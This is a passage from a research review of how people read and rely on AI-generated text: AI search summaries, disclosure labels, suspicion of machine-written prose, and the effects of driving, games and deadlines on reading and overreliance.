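Each participant completed ten tasks. In one, they imagined that they gave money to charity and wanted to know how much the average American gives. They clicked on a link that ran a prepared search and saw a copy of a Google results page, with the AI summary at the top and ten ordinary results below. They could open the results and had no time limit. The researchers had removed the source links from the summaries because the links complicated the eye tracking.

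People spent an average of 27.3 seconds looking at the summary and 14.8 seconds looking at the ten results, although the results contained 2.8 times as many words. This comes to 170 milliseconds of fixation per word for the summary and 34 for the results. People spent about 100 milliseconds per word on the first result, 70 on the second, and less than 50 on most of the lower ones.

An average reader needs about 250 milliseconds per word, so the time people spent on the summary was enough to read about two-thirds of it once at normal speed. This conversion is rough because fixation time leaves out the jumps between fixations, and people could have skimmed the whole summary or read half of it and then reread some. Reading time also varied widely across participants, with a standard deviation of 107 milliseconds per word, so some people had time to read everything and others only a small part.

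The summary may have attracted more attention because of its position. Only 44% of the average page was visible without scrolling, and people spent four times as long looking at that part as at the rest. Allawati and colleagues suspect that people's interest in the summary also mattered, since an earlier eye-tracking study found that advertisements at the top of a page attracted less attention than the first ordinary result. In a 2020 experiment they cite for comparison, a single direct answer above the results received 50% of fixation time, compared with 59% for the AI summaries. But the two experiments used different pages and participants, and the AI summary was always at the top, so the study cannot separate the effect of its content from that of its position.

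Participants' attention to the AI summary did not depend simply on their trust in it. Of the 33 who commented, 15 found the ordinary results more trustworthy, 12 preferred the AI summary, and the rest gave mixed answers or saw no difference. Eight mentioned the need to check the summary. People evidently spend time on summaries they would not rely on alone, perhaps because reading a summary first makes it easier to decide what to check.

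In the pilot sessions, participants took longer over the tasks when a researcher stayed in the room, so the researchers left before the main sessions began. This matters for laboratory measurements of reading in general, because an eye tracker or webcam may have a similar effect and can't be removed without losing the measurement.

A usability study from May 2025 seems to show much less reading. Growth Memo's *The first-ever UX Study of Google’s AI Overviews* reports that the median searcher scrolled through only 30% of an AI summary. Kevin Indig and Eric Van Buskirk, who wrote it, come from search marketing, the business of getting companies noticed in search results. The study's sponsors sell such services, and in the same week Indig's *AIO usability study* (2025) offered paying subscribers further data and tactics. The result may still be right, but clients who believe that nobody reads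 past the first few lines have a reason to pay for a mention there.

The study asked 70 Americans to carry out eight searches while talking through what they were doing, and six of the searches produced an AI summary. Analysts who reviewed the screen recordings judged that 86% of participants skimmed the summaries, although 88% had clicked to expand them. Typical viewing times were 30 to 45 seconds.

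The published figures contain an error. Growth Memo reports a median scroll depth of 30% and an average of 75%, and attributes the difference to a few outliers. But if half of all depths are 30% or less, the average cannot be higher than 65%, even if everyone else scrolled to the bottom. The 75% is probably the mistake, because the averages for different kinds of search ranged from 34% for discount codes to 54% for practical instructions.

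Even a correct median would not show that people read 30% of the text, because it measures how far they scrolled. Someone who never scrolls inside the summary scores 0%, though she may have read everything visible from the start, while someone who scrolls straight past it to the ordinary results could score 100%. Goodwin's trade-press article, *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews*, nevertheless treats scrolling as reading in its headline, though he cautioned that the sample was too small for broad conclusions. This measure, too, leaves out people who ignored the summary, because the analysts measured depth only for people who looked at it for at least five seconds.

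The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because people in both spent around half a minute on a summary. The Melbourne summaries were roughly 160 words long, judging by the times per word, and most of that can be read in half a minute. If the expanded summaries in the American study were longer, people would have read a smaller share of them in the same time. People may spend a fairly steady amount of time on a summary, so that the share they read depends mainly on its length. Neither study tested this, and doing so would require an experiment that varied only the length of the summary.

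### Machine-written prose

People might also read less closely because a machine wrote the text. The studies so far can't show whether this happens, because they did not compare the answers with human-written ones. Machine-written prose could differ from human prose in ways that change how people read it, even if they don't know its origin. People could also read the same words differently if a label said a machine wrote them, or if they only suspected it.

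*Do not assume that text generated by artificial intelligence is interchangeable with human writing* (Brown, 2025) describes how researchers in Denmark compared human writing with AI imitations. They had Microsoft's chatbot Copilot imitate Hans Christian Andersen, Karen Blixen and Søren Kierkegaard in passages of about 600 words. Finding a suitable prompt took about 60 attempts. Twelve adults then each read six short texts, some by the original authors and some by Copilot, and answered comprehension questions while a camera tracked their eyes.

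Readers' fixations were shorter and more frequent with the imitations than with the originals, which the researchers consider more consistent with skimming. But the imitations also had shorter sentences and fewer long words. People generally take in easier words faster, so the short fixations may mean that the text was easy rather than that readers cared less. Skimming also doesn't easily explain why readers' pupils were slightly larger for the imitations of Andersen and Blixen than for the originals, since larger pupils usually indicate more mental effort or interest.

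The study covered only twelve readers and three literary authors, so it is also weak evidence about how people read ordinary chatbot answers. Bolliger and Jäger (2025) tracked eye movements on six types of machine-written text and found that the type strongly affects how people read it. How people read a fairy tale in the style of Andersen may not predict how they read an explanation of a bank transfer. The difficulty of machine-written text can also be changed. *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (2026) proposes using eye-tracking data to steer a model towards text that is easier or harder to read. If Copilot's Kierkegaard is simpler than the real one, that finding is limited to one model and one prompt, and the Danish researchers warn that another version of Copilot might produce different results.

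### Labels

In June 2025, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026, *See, trust, and interact*) isolated the effect of labels by keeping the text the same and changing only what readers knew about it. They showed 60 students at a high school in Henan, China, six social media posts, each with a reply from an AI bot, and six news posts, each with an AI-generated image. One group saw no labels. A second group saw simple labels identifying the account as an AI bot or the image as AI-generated. A third group saw more detailed labels, which added a box explaining that a large language model had produced the reply, or a warning to judge the image carefully.

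The students' average total fixation times were:

| Label | Posts with bot replies | News posts with AI images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 seconds | 2.52 seconds |
| Simple | 1.35 seconds | 2.81 seconds |
| Detailed | 1.17 seconds | 2.26 seconds |

The simple label reduced viewing time for the bot replies by 21% and the detailed one by 31%. For the news posts, the simple label increased viewing time by 12%, while the detailed one reduced it by 10%. A label can therefore increase or reduce attention, depending on its wording and the content it is attached to.

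The drop for the bot replies does not clearly mean that students read less of what the bot wrote. When Chen and colleagues compared the separate parts of the screen, adjusting for size, they found no significant difference between the groups in attention to the reply itself. Students who saw the simple label looked more at the details of the bot's account. With the news posts, they looked more at both the image and the text, although the label was only about the image. The researchers see this as a sign that students were checking the facts.

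The students' trust partly fits that explanation. The simple label made them trust the bots more and the news posts less, and they spent less time on the bots and more on the news posts. This agrees with Kuhle's model, in which people check a source only if they are unsure about it. The detailed warning fits less well, because it made students less willing to share the news posts but also made them spend less time looking at them. They may have decided that a post with such a warning was not worth checking.

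The experiment had about 20 students in each group, and they looked at each item for only a second or two. It shows how labels affect glances at social media but provides no direct evidence about whether a label would make someone stop halfway through a long report.

Other label experiments have used longer texts but measured opinions instead of reading. In *Know Your Author* (2026), people who believed that a human had written a short story guessed that it had taken 148 minutes to write, compared with 75 minutes for those who saw no label and six for those who saw an AI label. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) collected 103 comments in which readers complained of laziness or a lack of human effort, and their judgements became harsher as the stated share of AI writing rose. These results show that readers care about the effort behind a text,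 but not whether they then read less of it.

### Suspicion

Some people say they stop reading as soon as a text seems machine-written. The Surfing Complexity post *I can't bear to read AI-generated prose* describes motivation to read falling to roughly zero when a document gives that impression. The blogger struggles to finish a design document that has to be read for work if AI seems to have written it. The post explains this as the breach of a contract under which writers should spend more time producing a document than readers spend on it. Readers who believe a story took six minutes to write could easily feel that this contract has been broken.

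The post calls the reaction irrational, because people read non-fiction to learn something and the origin of the words shouldn't matter. But there is a reasonable case for it. When writing took hours, the length of a document was some evidence that a person had thought its contents worth the trouble. If a document took a minute to generate, its length is no longer evidence of that, and the writer may not even have read it. In the stopping formula, suspecting that a text was generated lowers the reader's estimate of the benefit, *G*, and may also lower her estimate of the chance that the text is right. One commenter on the post similarly says that the accuracy of such text is harder to judge.

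The argument depends on the reader's ability to recognise machine-written text, and the author admits to being far from perfect at it. A reader who closes every suspicious document will also close some that a colleague wrote with care in a style that resembles a chatbot's, and she will never find out which ones.

The evidence here for the effect of suspicion is all self-reported, unlike the evidence for the effects of the text and of labels. People may exaggerate how quickly they give up, or remember only the texts whose style annoyed them. An experiment could test the claim by giving people two versions of the same document, one with a chatbot's mannerisms, and tracking how far they read.

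Even if the reaction is as strong as its author describes, it may not apply to chatbot users. The author regularly asks ChatGPT and Claude questions and reads the answers. Someone who asks a chatbot a question knows that a machine will answer and already has a reason to want the answer, while someone who receives an unrequested document has to find that reason in the text. This may help explain why people in Melbourne spent half a minute on summaries that answered their searches, but programmers in *An Eye for AI* never looked at about half of the code suggestions that appeared as they worked.

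## What happens when the text competes with a task that does not wait?

Drivers, pilots and people playing fast video games can't put the task aside while they read. The models of drivers' glances described earlier predict short looks at the text in such cases. Few experiments have tested what people do with a language model's text under these conditions, and the most direct one had only 13 participants.

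### A search-and-rescue game with a chat window

In that experiment, reported in *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (Oveisi and Manjunatha, 2026), people at Oklahoma State University played a computer game in which they explored rooms, found keys to locked doors, avoided fire and rescued victims. Players could see only the nearby part of the map. Victims looked like a symmetrical letter T, and decoys looked like a slightly lopsided one. Rescuing a living victim earned 10 points, choosing a decoy lost 10 and picking up a dead victim lost 20. Victims' health declined faster near fire, but players normally couldn't see it.

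Each person played three trials in random order, two with a language model and one without. A trial ended after 15 minutes or 1,000 moves, whichever came first. In the assisted trials, players could press a key for advice, which appeared in a chat area on the screen. The model used a table of the map, including each victim's chances of survival, to give the player one objective and a compass direction. Each request also revealed victims' health for five seconds. An eye tracker recorded where players looked.

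With the model, measured fixation time fell by 0.18 for the game area and rose by 0.09 for the chat area. The paper gives no unit, but if these are shares of all fixation time, the changes are 18 and 9 percentage points. Players earned 267 more points per trial and saved 0.02 more victims per move, but did not save significantly more victims in total. Oveisi and Manjunatha conclude that the model made people more efficient without making the mission more successful.

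The same pattern would appear if good advice shortened people's routes but reading it used up the time they saved. Victims per move doesn't count time a player spends standing still. Someone who saves ten victims in 500 moves scores twice as well as someone who saves ten in 1,000, even if both take the full 15 minutes. Testing this explanation would require the number of moves and the length of the pauses, and the paper reports neither.

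The game also put less time pressure on players than a real emergency would. Victims lost health with each step rather than each second, so nobody died while the player was reading. Reading used up some of the 15 minutes, but that made no difference to players who moved fast enough to run out of moves before they ran out of time.

### What the experiment can and can't separate

The text may have contributed little to the extra points. If players saved about as many victims as before, they could gain 267 points under the scoring rules only by making fewer mistakes, such as picking up 13 fewer dead victims or 27 fewer decoys. Seeing victims' health would help them avoid the dead ones even if they ignored the advice. Separating the two kinds of help would have required a condition that revealed health without any text.

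The briefing and the health display may have competed for players' attention. An average reader can take in about 20 words in the five seconds the display was visible, so it would have disappeared long before a player who started with a 50-word briefing finished reading.

The chat area gained only half the gaze that the game area lost. The other half may have gone to the keyboard, to other parts of the screen or to moments when the tracker lost the player's eyes, so reading the chat explains at most part of the drop. Gaze on the chat was also bound to rise somewhat, because the unassisted trial had no advice to read. The figure doesn't show how much of each message people read.

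Oveisi and Manjunatha's experiment provides no evidence about whether people read long advice less fully while playing. The model was instructed to write either a single sentence or a briefing of three to four sentences, and the two assisted trials probably differed in this way. But the paper reports only results with and without the model, and does not compare short messages with long ones.

The researchers also divided participants into "experts" and "novices". When the AI model was available, experts kept more of their attention on the game than novices did, by 0.11 on the same measure. If the statistical model uses novices as its baseline, as is usual, attention to the game area fell by 0.18 among novices and 0.07 among experts. Oveisi and Manjunatha suggest that experts kept up a "verification loop", checking the advice against the map, while novices relied on it more passively.

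An algorithm sorted people into two groups by how well they tracked moving objects and how quickly and accurately they found a T among lopsided shapes, so "expert" here does not mean experienced. Finding the T is very similar to telling victims from decoys, so the experts may have had attention to spare because they found the game easier. Looking at the game is also weak evidence that players were checking the advice, since they have to look at it to move. Deliberately wrong advice would show who was checking, and the researchers plan to include some in future work.

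With 13 people in two groups, one or two unusual players could produce a difference like this. The estimated effect on total victims saved is a rise of about 4%, but its standard error is so large that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 30% to a rise of about 55% (assuming the researchers used natural logarithms). The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model helped, hurt or made no difference to the outcome that would matter most in a real rescue.

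### Measuring attention with a buzzer

Another limitation of eye trackers in tasks like these is that people can look at one thing while thinking about another. A detection response task instead measures how much attention someone has left over from the main task. The person wears a small motor that vibrates every three to five seconds, and presses a button when they feel it. Responding takes very little thought, so the delay depends largely on how soon the person can spare some attention. When the main task demands more attention, people press later or miss the signal.

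Researchers have long used the method to study distraction in cars, and an international standard sets out how to score it. A press within a tenth of a second of the signal counts as accidental, and no press within two and a half seconds counts as a miss. People feel the signal instead of seeing it, so they can notice it without looking away from the text.

White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, used the method to study people reading code. Twenty computer science students each studied six short Java programs, two each of about 30, 45 and 70 lines. For one program of each length, they could ask Google's chatbot Gemini anything on a second screen. They worked alone on the other. The time limit was four to six minutes per program, depending on its length. They then answered four multiple-choice questions about the program, with the code still visible but without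 the chatbot.

The students' reactions were 11.2% slower with the chatbot than without it. The difference was 12.7% while they studied the code and 6.9% during the quiz, when they no longer had the chatbot. They also missed about 7% of signals with the chatbot, compared with 3% without it. Typing can't explain the result, because White and colleagues excluded all reactions made while students were typing. Including them would have raised the overall difference to 13.5%.

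The extra load did not bring better quiz results. Students averaged 3.22 out of 4 with the chatbot and 3.23 without it. But they got full marks on about half of the quizzes, so the chatbot had little room to improve their scores. It might still help with harder code.

Students also rated the effort and difficulty of each task, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two conditions. White and colleagues conclude that people don't notice how much attention they spend on the chatbot. This would fit the speedup illusion, in which people misjudge how much time AI saves them. But the ratings could easily have missed a modest difference, because there were only about 120 sets of them, one for each student and program, compared with 8,048 reactions. Students also gave their ratings after the quiz, which they always took without the chatbot. Despite the paper's title, the results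 don't show that the work felt easier with AI, only that it didn't feel clearly harder.

The reaction test also can't measure the effect of reading alone, because students using the chatbot had to think of questions, move between two screens and compare the replies with the code. As White and colleagues acknowledge, slow reactions aren't necessarily a bad sign, because a student absorbed in a good explanation would be slow to notice a buzz.

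The slower reactions during the quiz are harder to attribute to operating the chatbot. White and colleagues think that its users had formed a weaker understanding of the code and had to work harder to answer. Some students' comments support this. The chatbot's explanations competed with the code for their attention, and roughly a quarter of students relied on the explanations instead. One wrote, "I then almost exclusively read the LLM output instead of the code." Another student spent longer on the chatbot's "excessive" writing and felt that they had missed important information in the program itself as a result.

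One more student completed the experiment but never used the chatbot when it was available. The researchers excluded this student, which makes sense in a study of the drawbacks of using AI, but the results therefore don't cover people who decide that asking isn't worth the trouble.

### Talking to a chatbot while driving

A spoken answer leaves the eyes free, so it should be safer than text in a moving car. In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested how much attention it still takes. They recruited 32 drivers, excluded six and had the rest drive on public roads in Maryland while wearing eye-tracking glasses and a vibrating motor. Drivers talked to Gemini Live, the spoken version of Google's chatbot, through the car's system. For comparison, they made hands-free phone calls, drove with only the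 directions on the screen, and did a demanding memory test in which they judged sums while remembering a list of words. Two of the five researchers work for Google.

| Activity while driving | Signals missed | Average glance at the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Following directions on the screen | 29% | 0.58 seconds |
| Hands-free phone call | 43% | 0.60 seconds |
| One question to Gemini Live | 45% | 0.70 seconds |
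| Longer conversation with Gemini Live | 43% | 0.63 seconds |
| Memory test | 52% | 0.48 seconds |

Drivers talking to Gemini Live missed about one and a half times as many signals as those who were only following directions. In longer conversations, they took 0.99 seconds to answer the signals they caught, instead of 0.89. The load didn't increase as conversations went on, at least over the first six minutes.

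The median driver nevertheless gave the lowest possible mental effort rating to both talking with Gemini Live and following directions. Monk and colleagues consider the ratings broadly consistent with the objective measures, and drivers recognised that the memory test was hard. But the drivers didn't report the large difference between driving with a conversation and driving without one. This is better evidence than the students' ratings that people can overlook a real demand on their attention, although the coarse five-point scale may also have hidden a small difference in how the tasks felt.

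A driver who misses a buzz would not necessarily miss a pedestrian. Monk and colleagues cite large studies of everyday driving in which hands-free calls did not increase crash risk, possibly because drivers slow down or stop talking when traffic gets difficult. Since Gemini Live was about as demanding as a phone call, they conclude that the results support its safe use in cars. Glances at the screen were also, on average, far shorter than the two-second limit in American guidelines.

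Drivers who asked a single question looked at the road for an average of only 3.9 seconds between glances at the screen, less than the six seconds the researchers treat as enough to rebuild a picture of the traffic. In longer conversations, the average was 7.4 seconds. Drivers had to tap the screen twice to start each exchange, which may explain why the shortest exchanges had the worst pattern of glances.

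These drivers had no answers to read. Someone who reads a chatbot's reply while driving would presumably face a similar demand on their attention and also take their eyes off the road.

### Asking for advice in the middle of a match

Players of *League of Legends*, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map, face a milder version of the driver's problem. For *LeagueBot*, Lee, Cho and Yoo (2026) built a voice assistant that used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and live game data. Thirty-three novices played one match with the assistant and one without it, in random order. They averaged 66 conversational turns with the assistant in a match of about 26 minutes.

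Players found the game less mentally demanding with the assistant (4.58 versus 5.26 on the questionnaire) and felt less tense (3.61 versus 4.08). They won 47% of matches with the assistant and 56% without it, and their ratio of kills and assists to deaths was 3.47 with it and 2.54 without it, but neither difference was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues did not use a reaction test, and given the studies of students and drivers, players' ratings of demand and tension may be a poor measure of how much attention they had left.

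When the action was fastest, some players stopped asking. One said that answers sometimes took more than five seconds, so before a fight "I ended up not asking." The stopping formula can account for this. In the earlier example, the best reading time drops from 7 seconds to zero if the advice is worth only half as much, as it might be when the fight is half over before the answer arrives. A player who doesn't ask has no answer to ignore, but has still decided that the text isn't worth the time.

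Players also complained that the answers were too long. In a pilot with six people, the assistant listed several items to buy, and players had to wait for the end of the list because they couldn't skim speech as they could text. After the pilot, the researchers told the model to begin with its main recommendation and keep its answers short, but some players in the full experiment still wanted it to get to the point faster. Another player found it hard to play and listen at the same time, and said that the information "didn't fully register in my head".

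Players' control over when to ask also mattered. The pilot version sometimes spoke unprompted after a silence, which startled one player in the middle of a fight. A silent player may have nothing to do or may be concentrating. Lee and colleagues switched the feature off, so players in the main experiment could at least save their questions for quieter moments.

### Complacency when several tasks compete

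So far, the danger has been that model output draws attention away from the task. Research on older forms of automation found the opposite danger, that people busy with their own tasks pay too little attention to the machine. Researchers call this complacency and usually measure it by whether people notice when the automation fails.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. When people only had to monitor the automated system, they detected failures very efficiently, however much its reliability varied. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The review found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did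 not get rid of it. This is a reason to doubt that skilled users of a language model will keep checking it when they are busy, although the search-and-rescue researchers' account of their "experts" might suggest that they will.

The older results don't carry over directly to chatbots. An operator watches an automated system for failures, whereas a chatbot user has to read or hear at least part of the output to get any help from it. A user might therefore read every message without checking whether any of them are accurate.

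*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) may have found complacency with a language model. Eight licensed pilots went through a preflight checklist in a virtual Black Hawk helicopter, once with the checklist alone and twice with added guidance. Whenever a pilot went ten seconds without a new correct action, the guidance appeared as text, speech or a ghostly hand pointing at the control to use. In one guided condition, the system chose among these forms at random. In the other, a small Microsoft language model chose the form and the amount of detail based on the pilot's mental workload, which was estimated from sensors on the head.

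Pilots made about 55% more errors with the model's guidance than with the checklist alone, and about as many as with the random guidance. They did not finish significantly faster, although the paper's abstract reports shorter completion times. In interviews, they mostly praised the system for giving them the right information at the right moment. Wen and colleagues suspect that the pilots became complacent and concentrated less because they expected the system to help.

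Interruption could also explain the errors. The guidance appeared without being requested, and a pilot who looked up from the checklist to read a pop-up might lose their place. Eye-tracking results could help distinguish a pilot who read too much of the guidance from one who gave too little attention to the checklist, but the paper reports none. The sample was very small, and a preflight check takes place on the ground, where the task can be paused.

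*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that people busy with several tasks may also fall back on their earlier judgement of a system's reliability instead of updating it. In Kuhle's model, *p* would stay fixed while the real chance of a correct answer changed. A driver who had found a voice assistant accurate on familiar roads might go on trusting it in a strange city, where its directions were worse and the traffic left no time to check them. Nobody has yet shown that this happens, and the participants in that study had only one task, classifying ships.

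## Do people read less under a deadline?

Unlike a driver, someone working to a deadline can stop to read, but reading takes time from the rest of the work. In the stopping formula, a deadline raises *w*, the value of a second spent on the task, so people should read less. However, most experiments on deadlines measure whether people follow an AI system's advice, and few measure how much of it they read.

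### Sick aliens and a countdown

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) provides an early benchmark. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of treatment rules. For example, a rule might call for tranquilizers if an alien had migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure. Two medicines could be valid for the same alien, but the one based on more of its symptoms counted as the best.

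In an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, a simulated AI system recommended a medicine and gave a one-line reason. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that participants followed. Some participants saw the advice before answering. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The rest had no advice or a random mixture of all three arrangements.

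People under time pressure saw two timers, one for the whole session and one suggesting 60 seconds per alien. The second turned red at zero, but participants could carry on. In the main comparison, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the timers throughout or without them:

| Advice | Seconds per alien, no timer | Seconds per alien, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
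| None | 86 | 44 | n/a | n/a |
| Before answering | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| After a first answer | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Random mixture | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

When advice came first, the timer raised overreliance by 18 percentage points (*p* = 0.008). The paper gives no standardised effect size, but its standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 7 to 29 points. Under the timer, people who saw the advice first were also faster than people who saw it after giving a first answer, though the two groups took about equally long without a timer.

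Relying on the advice was a reasonable strategy. People who had no advice scored 66% without the timer and 51% with it, while those who saw the advice first scored 77% without the timer and 74% with it. Someone who copied every recommendation would have scored about 70%.

An earlier experiment with 159 people gave a weaker result. Each person worked for four five-minute blocks, with the timers on in every other block. When advice came first, overreliance was 56% with the timers and 51% without them. The difference was not significant, probably because people kept much the same pace and habits after the timers disappeared.

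Practice could explain part of this, since people get faster at a puzzle as they repeat it. But participants in the larger experiment had just as long to practise, and those who never saw a timer took 76 seconds per alien when advice came first, compared with an average of 48 seconds in the smaller experiment's blocks without a timer. The short blocks may have felt urgent even without a timer. If the habit does persist, someone who learns to rush through a chatbot's answers before one deadline may still rush when there is plenty of time.

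People also differed in how they used the advice. In pilot studies, many said they either ignored it or relied on it heavily. This fits Kuhle's model, in which people have only those two options once checking takes too much effort. In both experiments, people who followed more of the faulty advice in the first half of the session also tended to follow more of it in the second half. The less reliant half of participants scored higher than the AI system alone, even with the timer.

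Swaroop and colleagues also report that people who relied heavily on the AI worked faster, but the supporting statistics can't be right as printed. The paper gives correlations of −0.04 and −0.02 with *p*-values below 0.001, but correlations that close to zero would not be significant with about 140 people. The figures may be regression slopes.

### What people skipped

When advice came first, the timer cut the average time per alien by 35 seconds. The recommendation and its reason were about 14 words long, which an average reader finishes in under four seconds, so skipping them could explain only a small part of the reduction. Most of it must have come from spending less time on the puzzle itself. For people with no advice to read, the timer cut even more time, 42 seconds. The experiment is better evidence that people check less under a timer than that they read less of what the AI system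 wrote.

The rise in overreliance doesn't show that people skipped the explanation either. A participant might follow a faulty recommendation because she never read the reason, or because she read it and found it was true. Swaroop and colleagues point out that people could easily confirm that a second-best medicine was valid. Someone who read everything the AI system wrote, checked the reason against the rules and stopped there would still count as overreliant.

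About half of the faulty recommendations were for second-best medicines, so participants could have reached about 50% overreliance without following any that were plainly wrong. Overreliance was 41% without a timer and 59% with one, so it exceeded that level only under the timer. By this rough calculation, people under the timer gave the same answer as the AI system at least 18% of the time when it was plainly wrong. A few of those matches may have been coincidences, because a hurried person can make the same mistake without help.

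People can also follow wrong advice after taking longer over it. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people facing higher stakes deliberated longer and overrelied more on AI advice.

### Pressure before or after the advice

A timer can also make people follow advice less. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, had people give a first answer, see an AI system's suggestion and then make a final decision. They separately varied the time allowed before the first answer and after the suggestion. People with less time after the suggestion were usually less likely to follow it. The effect of cutting the time before the first answer depended on the task.

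The order of events may reconcile this with the alien experiment. A deadline may push people toward the quickest response, which is to copy the advice if they see it first and to keep their own answer if they already have one. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and it doesn't fit all of the results. Among Swaroop and colleagues' participants who answered first, overreliance rose slightly with the timer, although this explanation predicts that it would fall. They may have felt more rushed before the advice than after it, but the researchers did not test the two phases separately.

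In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) limited people's time only before the advice appeared. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds, then removed the faces and asked whether both photos showed the same person. Participants then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer.

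The verdict improved accuracy most when people had seen the faces for the shortest time. They may have trusted it more because they were less sure of themselves, but they also had more errors to correct. Once the faces were gone, they couldn't check the verdict however long they thought about it. The same pattern appeared in an earlier version of the experiment, but the effects were not significant, perhaps because people did so well without help that they had little room to improve.

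In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. Half of the images had a time limit. Under the limit, the experts relied more on the AI system's estimate, but they were no more likely to abandon a correct judgement for a wrong one, which happened in about 7% of the assisted assessments. When they did so under the limit, their estimates were further from the truth than without it.

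Part of the apparent increase in reliance could be noise. Rosbach and colleagues' main measure of reliance counts how far an expert's estimate moved between sessions, but not in which direction. If time pressure made the estimates less consistent, reliance would seem to rise even if nobody paid more attention to the AI system. However, in their regression, which does account for direction, the AI system's figure also had more weight under time pressure. They note that earlier research on other kinds of automation found more reliance under time pressure in some cases and less in others.

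Experiments like these say little about reading, because a percentage or a one-word verdict leaves nothing to skim.

### Ten minutes or thirty

When a chatbot answers in paragraphs, people have more text to skip. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people play members of a city council. A company had contaminated the town's water and was offering to deal with the damage if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had to write an essay explaining whether they would accept the offer, using seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder.

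Half of the participants were assigned 10 minutes and the rest 30. In a pilot without a time limit, people took 20 minutes on average. Some participants could use a chatbot throughout, some only in the first third of the time, some only in the last third and some not at all. The chatbot ran GPT-4o and had access to all seven documents. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors.

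The average scores were:

| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when they had ten minutes and the worst when they had thirty. The effect of access depended on the time available (*p* < 0.001), but the comparisons between individual groups are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. With ten minutes, people with early or continuous access scored significantly higher than those with late access, but not significantly higher than those with no access. With thirty minutes, no two groups' essay scores differed significantly.

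Of the participants with ten minutes and late access, 38% later described making little or no use of the chatbot. They had only the last three minutes and twenty seconds to ask it something, read the reply and work it into a nearly finished essay. Like the *League of Legends* players who stopped asking for advice before a fight, they may have decided that the answer would come too late to be worth reading.

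Among people with ten minutes and continuous access, 26% put the chatbot's text straight into their essays. Another 28% mainly asked it to explain the documents or find evidence in them, and 22% asked for summaries. Summaries were the most common use among people with early access, at 36%.

The 26% is not the share of people who used text without reading it. The software logged copying and pasting, and only three of the 50 people in that group (6%) had pasted anything from the chatbot into their essays. The category also included people who let the chatbot supply arguments, which they could have put in their own words. Even those three may have read the text before pasting it. Zhi and colleagues recorded which documents people opened, but not how long they looked at the chatbot's replies.

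People got less from the chatbot when they were short of time. With continuous access, they received an average of 3.5 valid arguments in ten minutes and 6.7 in thirty. A deadline can therefore reduce how much people read by reducing how much they ask for. The essays of people with thirty minutes contained only 4.4 valid arguments on average, so an average of at least two arguments per person went unused, because people either missed them or read them and left them out.

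### Why an early summary helps, then hurts

Ten minutes is too short for most people to study seven documents and write a good essay about them, and a summary quickly gives them something to write. With thirty minutes, people can find arguments for themselves, but those who started with the chatbot mostly didn't. Compared with essays written in ten minutes, theirs contained only 0.3 more of the writer's own arguments with early access and 0.1 more with continuous access. The increase was 1.8 for people with late access and 2.1 for those with none. While writing, people with continuous access opened 2.4 different documents on average, compared with 3.6 for those without the chatbot.

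Zhi and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's first answers anchored people, influencing which documents and ideas they then considered. If essay scores rise along the benefit curve behind the stopping formula, the averages for continuous access and no access imply that the chatbot raises the rate *k* from 0.04 to 0.13 per minute but lowers the ceiling *G* from 8.1 to 4.8. The two curves cross at about 19 minutes. This calculation is not in the paper and doesn't test the explanation, because this kind of curve can fit almost any two rising scores.

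People had to stay until the time ran out, and their pay didn't depend on the essay, so having something better to do doesn't explain why they stopped looking. They may have wanted to save effort, or thought that the chatbot had already found everything important. The second reason would be hard for them to notice, and people's ratings of their own critical thinking did not differ significantly between the access groups.

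After the task, participants wrote down what they remembered of each document. With thirty minutes, people without the chatbot recalled the main idea of 3.0 of the seven documents, and those with continuous access recalled 2.0. With ten minutes, every group recalled about two. The extra twenty minutes therefore added almost nothing to what people with continuous access remembered of the documents. The test didn't cover the chatbot's replies, so they may have remembered those better.

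Late access to the chatbot worked well when people had time to use it. Of the 48 people who had it for the last ten of their thirty minutes, 15 made their essays more balanced then. Eight of those 15 had argued only against the offer, and they added an average of 2.2 arguments for it that also appeared in the chatbot's replies. They had probably read at least those parts of the replies, since few people in the group pasted anything.

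### Reading time and gaze

Testing whether people read less of a chatbot's text under a deadline requires an experiment that varies the deadline and records gaze or reading time. A search found no such experiments published since 2025. The search-and-rescue game and the study of students reading code both had time limits, but neither compared shorter and longer limits on the same task.

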